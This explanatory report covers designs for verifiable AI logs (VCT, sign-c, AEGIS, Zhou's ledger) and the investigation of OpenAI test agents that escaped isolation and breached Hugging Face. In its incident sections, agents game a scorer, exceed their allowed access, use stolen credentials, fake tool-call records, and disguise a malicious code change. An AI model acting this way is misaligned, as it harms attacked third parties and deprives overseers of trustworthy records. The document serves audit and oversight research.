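The symbol ‖ means that the system joins the items before hashing. Suppose the assistant offers the shopper £25, and she presses a button to get another answer, which offers £40. VCT keeps both answers, each at the end of its own branch from the same point in the conversation. The last hashes of all the branches form a Merkle tree for the conversation, and the roots of all her conversation trees form another tree for her account. Changing one word in any old message would therefore change the root of the account tree.

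The user's device and the server both sign the account root together with the time. The server stores the conversations, and the device needs to keep only its keys, the latest root, the two signatures and the times of its last synchronisation. Whenever the server adds a message, it sends a proof that the new root follows from the old one, and the device checks the proof before signing. Neither the server nor the user can later deny a history they have signed. However, if the server loses the text, the device can't restore it.

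When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces its root with a hash of a deletion label, the old root and the time of deletion. The server can then erase the text. An auditor would still see that the account once contained a conversation and when the user deleted it. Anyone who had kept a full copy could prove it was genuine by recalculating the old root, and a user who deleted the conversation for privacy may not want that to be possible.

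Deletion also causes conflicts between devices. If the shopper deletes a conversation on her phone while her laptop is adding a message to it, the two versions of the account contradict each other. VCT therefore accepts a deletion only from a device that has the latest root, and every other device must acknowledge it before adding anything. New messages are easier to reconcile. If both devices continue the same conversation at once, VCT keeps both continuations as separate branches.

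### A server that shows two histories

A dishonest server could show the phone a history in which the assistant promised £40 and show the laptop one in which it didn't. Each history could have valid hashes and signatures. To detect this, VCT has the two devices synchronise, pause their chats and then exchange their latest signed roots over an encrypted connection that the server can't read. If the roots differ, the user holds two incompatible histories that the server has signed.

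The server could try to repair the damage by giving the laptop an old history and supplying the missing messages later. But the laptop checks the time of each message and rejects any that already existed when it last synchronised but that the server left out.

Xing and colleagues' procedure for third parties checks that all the signatures are valid and that the two roots differ. But the root changes with every new message, so two honest roots from Monday and Tuesday would also pass, and a dishonest user could present them as proof that the server had cheated. An outside auditor would have to establish separately that both devices were up to date when they made the comparison.

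VCT needs little storage if the messages are long. Xing and colleagues report an overhead of 0.9% in a test with 20 conversations and about 21 KB of text per node. The hashes, signatures and related data took up 20,896 bytes, or roughly 200 bytes per node, compared with about 2.30 MB of text. With placeholder messages of about 41 bytes per node, the overhead was 299%. At 200 bytes per node, it would be around 40% for a shop's chat with 500 bytes per question and answer. The tests didn't cover years of use, during which old roots and signatures pile up.

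VCT covers only two parties. If the shopper and the shop used it, an auditor could establish what each had sent the other, and a forged promise in the shopper's copy of the history would not match the signed root. But the auditor would learn nothing about what the gateway or the model provider did. The shop could also use VCT with its model provider, but if a gateway between them compressed the prompt, the shop and the provider would compute different hashes and could never agree on a root.

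### Signing only what the application will act on

Signatures on individual responses have a similar problem. If the model provider signs the exact text of its response, a gateway that reorders the fields of the refund call or removes a space will break the signature, even though the call means the same thing. If the shop's software rejects every response with a broken signature, it will reject responses from honest gateways. If it accepts some of them, a dishonest gateway can break the signature on purpose.

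Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, solve this by signing less. In their scheme, sign-c, the signature covers the tool calls in order, with the ID, name and arguments of each, and the reason the model stopped. Both ends canonicalise these (convert them to an agreed form) before hashing. The signed value has four parts:

b = (session, turn number, hash of the request, hash of the tool calls and stop reason)

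The first three parts prevent a gateway from reusing a genuine signature. If it resent yesterday's signed refund call, the session or turn number would be wrong.

The researchers used 439 pairs of original and altered responses to test how much of a response to sign. When the signature left out the tool calls, the check missed the alterations. When it included the surrounding prose, the check rejected every response that a relay had reformatted. A signature on the raw bytes failed when the relay reordered a single field.

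A gateway could also remove the signature and claim that the provider doesn't sign. To prevent this, a small program running alongside the customer's application keeps a list of providers that sign, along with their public keys, and rejects any unsigned response from them. The customer has to get this list from somewhere other than the gateway. A dishonest gateway can still withhold a response, but the customer will notice.

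sign-c raised no false alarms on 694 unaltered responses, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. It also rejected all 411 altered responses from two sets of programming tasks. The only harmless changes in the test were reordered fields and different spacing. Luo and colleagues designed the agreed form to fit both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, but they didn't test a gateway that translates between them, as the one in the refund case does. Nor did they test responses that a gateway receives in small pieces and reassembles. No model provider took part, so the researchers' own software did the signing in the provider's place.

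If the application stored these signatures with its log, an auditor could also use them to verify that the provider's key had signed a refund call for £40, and she would notice if a router had changed it to £400. But the signatures don't cover prose, so they would not expose a forged message in which the assistant promises a refund. A provider that wanted to protect such promises would have to sign the prose too and persuade gateways to pass it on unchanged.

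### Routers inside sealed hardware

A router can run in a way that prevents its operator from making changes, instead of detecting them afterwards. AEGIS, the system in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, puts the part of a router that handles text inside a secure enclave, where even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The rest of the router, including billing and the choice of account, stays outside and never receives the text.

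The customer needs to know which program is running in the enclave. For this, AEGIS uses attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a machine:

1. The operator publishes the program's source code and a hash of the finished program. It enters both in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed.
2. The customer, or someone the customer trusts, reviews the source code, builds the program from it and checks that the hash matches.
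3. At the start of a session, the customer's software sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns a statement that contains this number, the program's hash and the certificate for the connection, all signed by the hardware.
4. If everything matches, the customer's software sends the request. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.

The program passes text on byte for byte. It can send requests only to destinations on a list built into the program, and it leaves the name of the requested model unchanged. The operator therefore can't substitute a cheaper model by editing the request, but can still choose among the approved destinations.

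Someone has to review the source code, so the researchers kept the core program to 851 lines. To see whether AI coding tools could help with the review, they planted ten errors in a small version. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported an error in the clean version. The test was small, and a malicious author might hide an error more carefully than the researchers did.

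AEGIS is simple because its router passes everything on unchanged. It therefore can't translate between formats, compress long prompts or add a system prompt, which are features many companies pay for in a gateway. Another gateway, from the company OpenGradient, does its processing inside the enclave. Its program has 10,434 lines, compared with 1,236 for AEGIS by the same method of counting, so a reviewer has far more to check.

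OpenGradient's gateway signs a hash of each response, which the customer can keep as a receipt for a later audit. AEGIS protects the text in transit but logs no messages and issues no receipts, so an auditor would have nothing to examine a year later. The AEGIS paper suggests that an operator could add receipts.

In the refund case, a useful receipt would contain separate hashes of the enclave's program, the incoming text and the outgoing text, along with the next destination. If the gateway had compressed the prompt, the two text hashes would differ, and the auditor would know that the change happened inside this gateway and which program made it.

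Receipts would also help with hidden intermediaries. When routers buy from one another, the customer can check only the first enclave. The AEGIS paper proposes that each enclave check the next one before forwarding anything, but its prototype has only one router.

### One missing record out of four

An auditor of a provider chain has to combine evidence from several companies, so a gap at one affects what she can conclude about the others. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) states a theorem that if one agent inside a chain of AI agents is unverifiable, nobody can verify the behaviour of later agents end to end. The auditor may be able to rerun a later agent on its recorded input, but she can't establish that the earlier agents should have produced that input.

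The refund can serve as an example, with the application, the gateway, the model provider and the payment company as four stages. A simple way to measure the damage from a missing record is to count how far the auditor gets from the start before the evidence breaks off. Let d be the largest number k for which two conditions hold:

- each of the stages 1 to k has a record that passes its integrity check
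- what each of these stages received matches what the previous one passed on

With all four records, and if everything matches, d is 4. The table shows what happens if one record is missing.

| Missing record | d | What the auditor can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 0 | what the shop's software sent, and why it carried out the refund |
| Gateway | 1 | how the text changed between the application and the model provider |
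| Model provider | 2 | which text the model worked from, and whether it asked for £40 |
| Payment company | 3 | whether the money moved, from a source other than the shop |

In the earlier example, the gateway's record is missing, and the hash of the text the application sent differs from the hash of the text the model provider received. The remaining records still show that the model output a request for £40 and that someone paid it, but the auditor can't tell whether the gateway removed the £15 while compressing the prompt at its customer's request or for some other reason. A second, hidden intermediary could also have removed it.

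If the two hashes had matched, the gap would hardly matter, because the auditor would know that the text had arrived unchanged, whoever had carried it. She could treat the application and the model provider as adjacent in the chain and continue from there. The count is therefore pessimistic. A d of 0 is also less serious than it looks, because the gateway may have a full copy of what the application sent.

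Zhou, who works for a technology company, also designed a shared ledger for such chains. Each entry lists the agents involved, the settings needed to rerun the step, and hashes of the input and output. The entries are individually signed and linked in a hash chain. The ledger contains no text, so several companies could share it without showing each other their customers' conversations. An auditor would have to get the text from whichever company still had it and check it against the hashes.

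In the same design, every agent has a certificate with a hash of its list of tools. If someone gives the agent a new tool, the hash changes and the certificate stops working until a person or organisation approves the change. An auditor could use this to check whether the shop's assistant had permission to issue refunds on the day in question. The hash covers a tool's code if the source is published, but only the name, version and interface description if the tool is closed, so the payment company could change how its refund tool works without affecting the certificate.

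When an agent has no special hardware, this design checks its steps by rerunning them, which works better for models that reproduce their own output consistently. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in this consistency. He recommends using the more consistent models in the middle of a chain, where an unverifiable step does the most damage, though a shop would probably choose its model for other reasons.

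### What it costs

| Design | Added time | Conditions of the test |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 8.5 to 9.1 ms per update; 58 ms to merge changes from several devices | 20 conversations, about 21 KB of text per node, no network or disk |
| sign-c | 2.97 ms per response | model calls with a median of 17.8 seconds |
| AEGIS | 5.7 ms per small request; 12 ms to open a session | a local program in place of the model provider |
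| Zhou's certificates and ledger | less than 0.02% of the total time | chains of 5 to 20 agents with real model calls |

A user who waits several seconds for an answer would not notice any of these delays. Relaying the request accounts for 3.7 ms of AEGIS's 5.7 ms, and the enclave adds the other 2.0 ms. Large requests take longer, with a median of 52 ms for 1 MB and 183 ms for 4 MB, because the system has to encrypt every byte and move it in and out of the enclave. VCT slows down as an account grows. With very short messages, an update took about 0.3 ms in a nearly empty account and about 7 ms in one with 100 conversations. The prototype recalculates more hashes than necessary, so a better implementation should be faster.

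The researchers took all of these measurements on their own prototypes, not on a company's live service. The larger obstacles are probably organisational. sign-c requires model providers to sign their responses, AEGIS requires gateways to give up features that their customers pay for, and hashes are of little use to an auditor unless someone stores the text.

### Examining one conversation without opening the others

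With a Merkle tree, an auditor can examine one refund without reading every conversation the shop has had. The company can give her the relevant conversation and a short proof that it belongs to the account. In VCT, this proof was 256 bytes for an account with 100 conversations.

Xing and colleagues keep each user's conversations in a separate tree because they consider a single log of everyone's chats incompatible with privacy. An auditor who has companies commit to their logs before she draws her sample needs a single commitment covering all users. A company could provide one by building another Merkle tree from the roots of the users' trees. This would reveal nothing about other users' conversations, and with a million users it would add about 20 hashes to each proof.

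Examining a single message is harder. In VCT, each node's hash covers the full text of the question and answer. To connect an early message to the end of its branch, the auditor has to recalculate the hash of every later node, which requires the later text. If the shopper went on to mention an illness, the auditor would have to read about it to verify a promise made five minutes earlier. The company could avoid this by hashing each text separately and including only that hash in the node. The auditor could then check the chain using the hashes and request the text of only one message.

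VCT also lets a user share selected messages with someone else. The server copies them into a separate hash chain, and both the user and the server sign its last hash. The recipient can verify that nobody has changed, removed or reordered anything since the signing, even if the user later deletes the original conversation. But the new chain has no link to the messages the user left out, so the recipient can't tell how many there were. The shopper could share the message in which the assistant promised her £40 and leave out the next one, in which it corrected itself.

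Sometimes an auditor needs only the answer to a question about the records. For the tools in an agent's certificate, Zhou suggests BBS+ signatures, which let a company prove a statement about a signed document without revealing the rest. The shop could prove, for instance, that its assistant's certificate includes a certain permission while keeping the list of its other tools private. This works for fixed fields, but it can't determine whether a conversation contains a misleading promise.

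Answering questions like that requires reading the text. A program inside an enclave could do this and give the auditor only the result. The working draft on checking compliance with an AI treaty contains a similar idea. AEGIS includes a procedure for checking a program before sending it any text, which the shop could use to establish what the auditor's program does before handing over its customers' conversations.

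The program could be an AI model that reports only how many broken promises it finds. The auditor and the shop would both have to trust the model's judgement without being able to read the conversations to check it. A shopper might also have written a message to influence the model. The two sides could agree to let a person read a small random sample of the conversations to estimate the model's error rate, though this would reduce privacy.

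### Where the protection ends

None of these designs can protect a record that nobody wrote. VCT adds a question to the history only when a valid answer arrives, so a request that timed out is not recorded, even if a model host had already produced a refund call. The server also waits for the user's signature before it commits a new message. Either side can therefore keep an exchange out of the signed history by stopping halfway, for example after reading an answer it doesn't like. An auditor could use sign-c's turn numbers to find some gaps. If the application had signed responses for turns 1, 2 and 4, she would know to ask about turn 3, but she would need another company's log to discover a missing turn 5.

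As with any signed record, information that was false when it was recorded passes every check. Xing and colleagues state that VCT shows what a model answered but not whether the answer was correct. AEGIS assumes that the model provider is honest. If the provider secretly uses a cheaper model, the enclave will deliver that model's answer unchanged.

Two signatures show only that two parties agree. If the shopper and the shop wanted to deceive the payment company, they could write a new history that includes a suitable complaint and both sign it. Xing and colleagues don't cover such collusion. Their threat model allows either party to cheat, but their list of limitations describes the participants as honest but curious, meaning that they follow the rules but try to learn more than they should. The best protection is for an outsider to hold an earlier root, because the two parties can't change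 what came before it without contradicting their own signatures. In a longer chain, the gateway and the model provider could agree on a false account of what passed between them. The application's record could expose the lie only if it contains something that contradicts their account.

Signatures also depend on secret keys, so a thief who steals the server's key can sign false histories in the company's name. VCT has no procedure for replacing a stolen key. All of a user's devices share one key, so an auditor can't tell which device made a signature. The devices calculate this key partly from the user's password, so changing the password changes the key, and someone has to keep the old public key to verify older records. Registering each signed root with a transparency service, as Birkholz and colleagues propose for agent records, would limit the damage from a stolen key.

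AEGIS and similar systems depend on their hardware. The AEGIS prototype uses Amazon's enclaves, so the customer has to trust Amazon's design and the key Amazon uses to sign attestations. Researchers have broken the protection of other secure processors, in some cases by observing how a program uses memory. If an attacker could forge attestations, customers would send their text to a program they had never reviewed, and all the checks would succeed. Even with sound hardware, the operator can see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces of a response. Researchers have previously reconstructed text from this information, which AEGIS doesn't disguise.

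The table compares the designs by the three properties, assuming that the keys and hardware are secure.

| Design | Integrity | Completeness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | every message that both sides have signed for | no removals from the signed history; nothing about messages that never entered it | what the two sides agreed had passed between them |
| sign-c | tool calls and the reason the model stopped | gaps in turn numbers, if the application keeps the signatures | which provider's key signed the call |
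| AEGIS | text in transit through one router | none, because it keeps no messages | which program passed the text on |
| Zhou's ledger | hashes of inputs and outputs | no removals between entries; nothing about steps that nobody entered | whether a rerun gives a similar output |

Records from two independent companies with different interests are better evidence of what happened than any of these designs alone. The shop might gain from logging a refund it never paid, but the payment company has no reason to confirm it. If their records disagree, the auditor can ask the shopper for her bank statement, which neither company controls.

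## Investigations and court cases that relied on AI logs

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered that they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had just stopped an intruder on its servers. OpenAI had found that AI agents were breaking out of the environment for one of its internal tests. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and OpenAI had intended to isolate them from the internet and from each other. The two companies' records had no trace ID in common, so they had to match them using whatever details appeared in both.

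| Who held them | Records | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | logs of its own platform, and some of the agents' logs, which it recovered from an outside machine | what the intruder did on its servers, and when |
| OpenAI | security alerts, transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages agents sent each other | which models took part, how many agents, and what they wrote about their reasons |
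| An outside storage service | files that agents had left in a customer's account | that both investigations involved the same credentials |

### Four days to find the match

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, three days after the intruder's last known activity on the company's servers. By then, the company had used an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran an openly available model on its own machines. The company reconstructed much of what the intruder had done, but it didn't know which model was behind the attack.

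OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the investigation from OpenAI's side. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led it to the ExploitGym test. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had left with the outside storage service, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

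The match therefore came four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after the attack ended. The credentials made the match possible, like the payment reference in the refund example, because both companies had a copy for their own reasons. But the match also depended on luck, because the agents had left the files where OpenAI could find them and Hugging Face had published its disclosure before OpenAI called.

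OpenAI had records of similar behaviour much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages through Artifactory, a store of software packages the agents were allowed to use, and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, so they shut down the store and preserved its contents. The incident-response leaders still didn't see the significance of the messages, and the tests resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

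Staff had already read some of the relevant records, so more logging would not have solved this problem. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the outside investigators did not check this claim.

### The same attack in two sets of records

The two companies' records gave different impressions of who attacked and why. Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on the outside machine that the agents had used as a base, then compared them with its own platform logs. In the timeline, it refers to the attacker as "the agent" and concludes that the agent's goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions.

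Outside investigators who examined OpenAI's records reached a different conclusion. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 agents had taken part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many had an impossible task and were already confident that no legitimate solution existed, so they looked for a way to trick the scorer.

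Hugging Face couldn't have learned this from its server logs, which contained the agents' commands but not their reasoning. But written reasoning can mislead, and OpenAI interpreted the same kind of evidence differently. Its August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The disagreement is about the attack's purpose, not what happened on Hugging Face's servers, and it could affect how OpenAI tries to prevent a repeat.

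### How the investigators tested whether they had everything

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI gave them transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning of one agent, and a copy of the message board that agents had improvised in Artifactory.

The message board allowed them to test whether the transcripts were complete. An agent had written each message, so they could pick messages at random and look for the writers' transcripts. After the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of the 15 to a writer. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. It then repeated the test with a larger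 sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every transcript in the relevant tests that mentioned the message board by name. This brought the total to about 1,300.

| | Set after the first visit | Final set |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | about 285 | about 1,300 |
| OpenAI's selection rule | signs of the intrusion | name of the message board |
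| Estimated share of activity covered | roughly 30% | a bit over 90% |

In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. They linked six more to an agent or its script without finding the action, often because part of the transcript was missing, and could not identify a writer for the last one. They concluded that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true rate of untraced messages of up to about 5%. The figure in the table is lower than 95% because many transcripts had gaps.

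An auditor could use the same method in a provider chain by drawing random entries from the payment company's log and looking for matching ones in the application's. But the message board and the transcripts both came from OpenAI. To test them against an independent source, the investigators would have had to draw actions from Hugging Face's logs and look for them in the transcripts. The transcripts do support Hugging Face's report that the attack ended on July 13, when it cut the agents off.

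### Who read the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read them all in the time available. They had AI agents search the whole set for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. The investigators then read passages that the agents had picked out, a few random passages, and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed to. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript.

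The reading agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's submission of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked samples of the reading agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages, and expect that they missed some errors.

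The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the attacking agents. The other 95% or so used an internal OpenAI prototype. The investigators saw no sign that the reading agents had lied to protect the attackers, but doubt they would have noticed such lies. An auditor who uses AI to read records should therefore choose a model unconnected with the case.

Even counting the messages was difficult. The relevant part of the message board contained about 1.2 million entries, but about 1.05 million of them were pieces of only 5,855 files, because an agent had to split a large file into hundreds of pieces to post it. After reassembling the pieces, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files. A count based on the agents' transcripts came to about 110,000, probably because it included messages that agents had tried and failed to post. An auditor who compared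 one company's raw entries with another's reassembled messages would find a difference even if no records were missing.

### Rebuilding the times of the agents' actions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but none for individual actions. OpenAI said recovering the missing times was not feasible within the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for points where an agent had received the time, for example by requesting the date from its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

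To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. These tests overrepresent stretches with many known times. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

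The reconstructed times are accurate enough to establish that the agents found Hugging Face credentials before they attacked. They would often be too imprecise to identify which of several hundred agents sent a particular command to Hugging Face's servers if many were sending similar commands in the same minute. A trace ID or a timestamp recorded with each action would have made this reconstruction unnecessary.

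### Transcripts that the agents had altered

In at least 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, agents faked tool calls so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments like this one. The investigators could not rule out subtler fakes, and their search missed some they knew about from other evidence.

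The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had not turned on any such check. The investigators found no sign that the agents were trying to deceive anyone investigating later, but a faked command would mislead a human reader too.

OpenAI appears to contradict this finding, reporting that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs or attempts, so the investigators' findings do not prove its statement false, although a LessWrong essay on the incident claims they do. But Wijk and colleagues guess that a scoring model would have read transcripts like the ones they received, some of which contained fakes. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators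 had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, so neither resolves the question.

The essay proposes that the software carrying out an agent's tool calls sign each record with a key the agent can't reach. That software would have to run outside the agent's environment, because these agents had replaced part of the system that executed their commands. Hugging Face's logs offered another check, because a command that reached its servers could leave a trace there whatever the agent's transcript showed.

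### What the records could not settle

The most important gap concerns the message board, which agents may have altered before OpenAI copied it on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to a system that ran Artifactory, which probably let them edit or delete messages. The investigators thought major changes were unlikely because, in the transcripts they had, agents tried to delete messages but never succeeded. However, they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy. If OpenAI had stored a daily hash of the board's contents elsewhere, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed the older messages.

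When an agent's environment crashed and restarted from an earlier state, the transcript of what the agent had done since that state disappeared. The investigators estimate that this erased the records of 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. A large group of agents stopped at about the same time early on July 12, and the investigators do not know why.

They could not fill these gaps by running the agents again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype behind most of the attack and said that even its own researchers had no access to it. This precaution was sensible, but it ruled out even the unreliable replay that is possible with a model still in service.

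The agreement with OpenAI imposed other limits. The investigation excluded the extent of the damage, attacks on targets unrelated to Hugging Face, and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had contained more than 100. The investigators stated that any removal important to their conclusions was noted in the report. They relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts themselves were unedited, and had not noticed any edits.

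Other affected companies depended on OpenAI's records even more. OpenAI said in a July 28 update that agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They had only read data in two of them. Such access may look to the service like an ordinary login by the account's owner, who might not find out until OpenAI reports it.

### A random sample ordered by a court

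OpenAI was cooperating with the investigators, but its first selection of transcripts still missed most of the attack. In a lawsuit, the company that holds the logs has a stronger reason to choose a narrow search. This was an issue in the copyright case that The New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI in a federal court in New York. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their articles.

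In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing information that identified users. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant and that disclosing them would invade users' privacy. It proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

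OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer conversations, but the news organisations would have had to trust OpenAI's search. They also needed the irrelevant conversations to calculate how common the relevant ones were. A sample of this size is large enough to measure rare behaviour, since something that happens in one conversation in a million should appear about 20 times. However, the sample contains only OpenAI's record of each conversation.

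### From a famous breach to an ordinary refund

The Hugging Face investigation had resources that few others will have, and that a shopper with a £40 complaint would not get. OpenAI owned the models, ran the agents and stored their full reasoning, so the investigators didn't need to collect that material from several companies. OpenAI also made researchers available for interviews and raised the limits on how much text the investigators could process.

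Short retention periods would also be a problem. The investigators received their nearly complete set of transcripts on August 15, 33 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 30-day retention period for ordinary customer requests would have expired by then.

A random 1% sample of the agents' transcripts would have included those of about seven of the roughly 700 attackers. That would probably have revealed that something was wrong, but not how hundreds of agents divided the work. The investigators struggled even with 285 transcripts. They at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

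The case also can't show how often AI records are incomplete or altered. It became public because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI recognised its own part in it, but incidents that neither side notices go unreported. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. This would produce more cases, but only ones that someone had noticed. To estimate how often ordinary records fail, an auditor would have to sample interactions at random, including ones nobody had complained about, and try to match the records of each.
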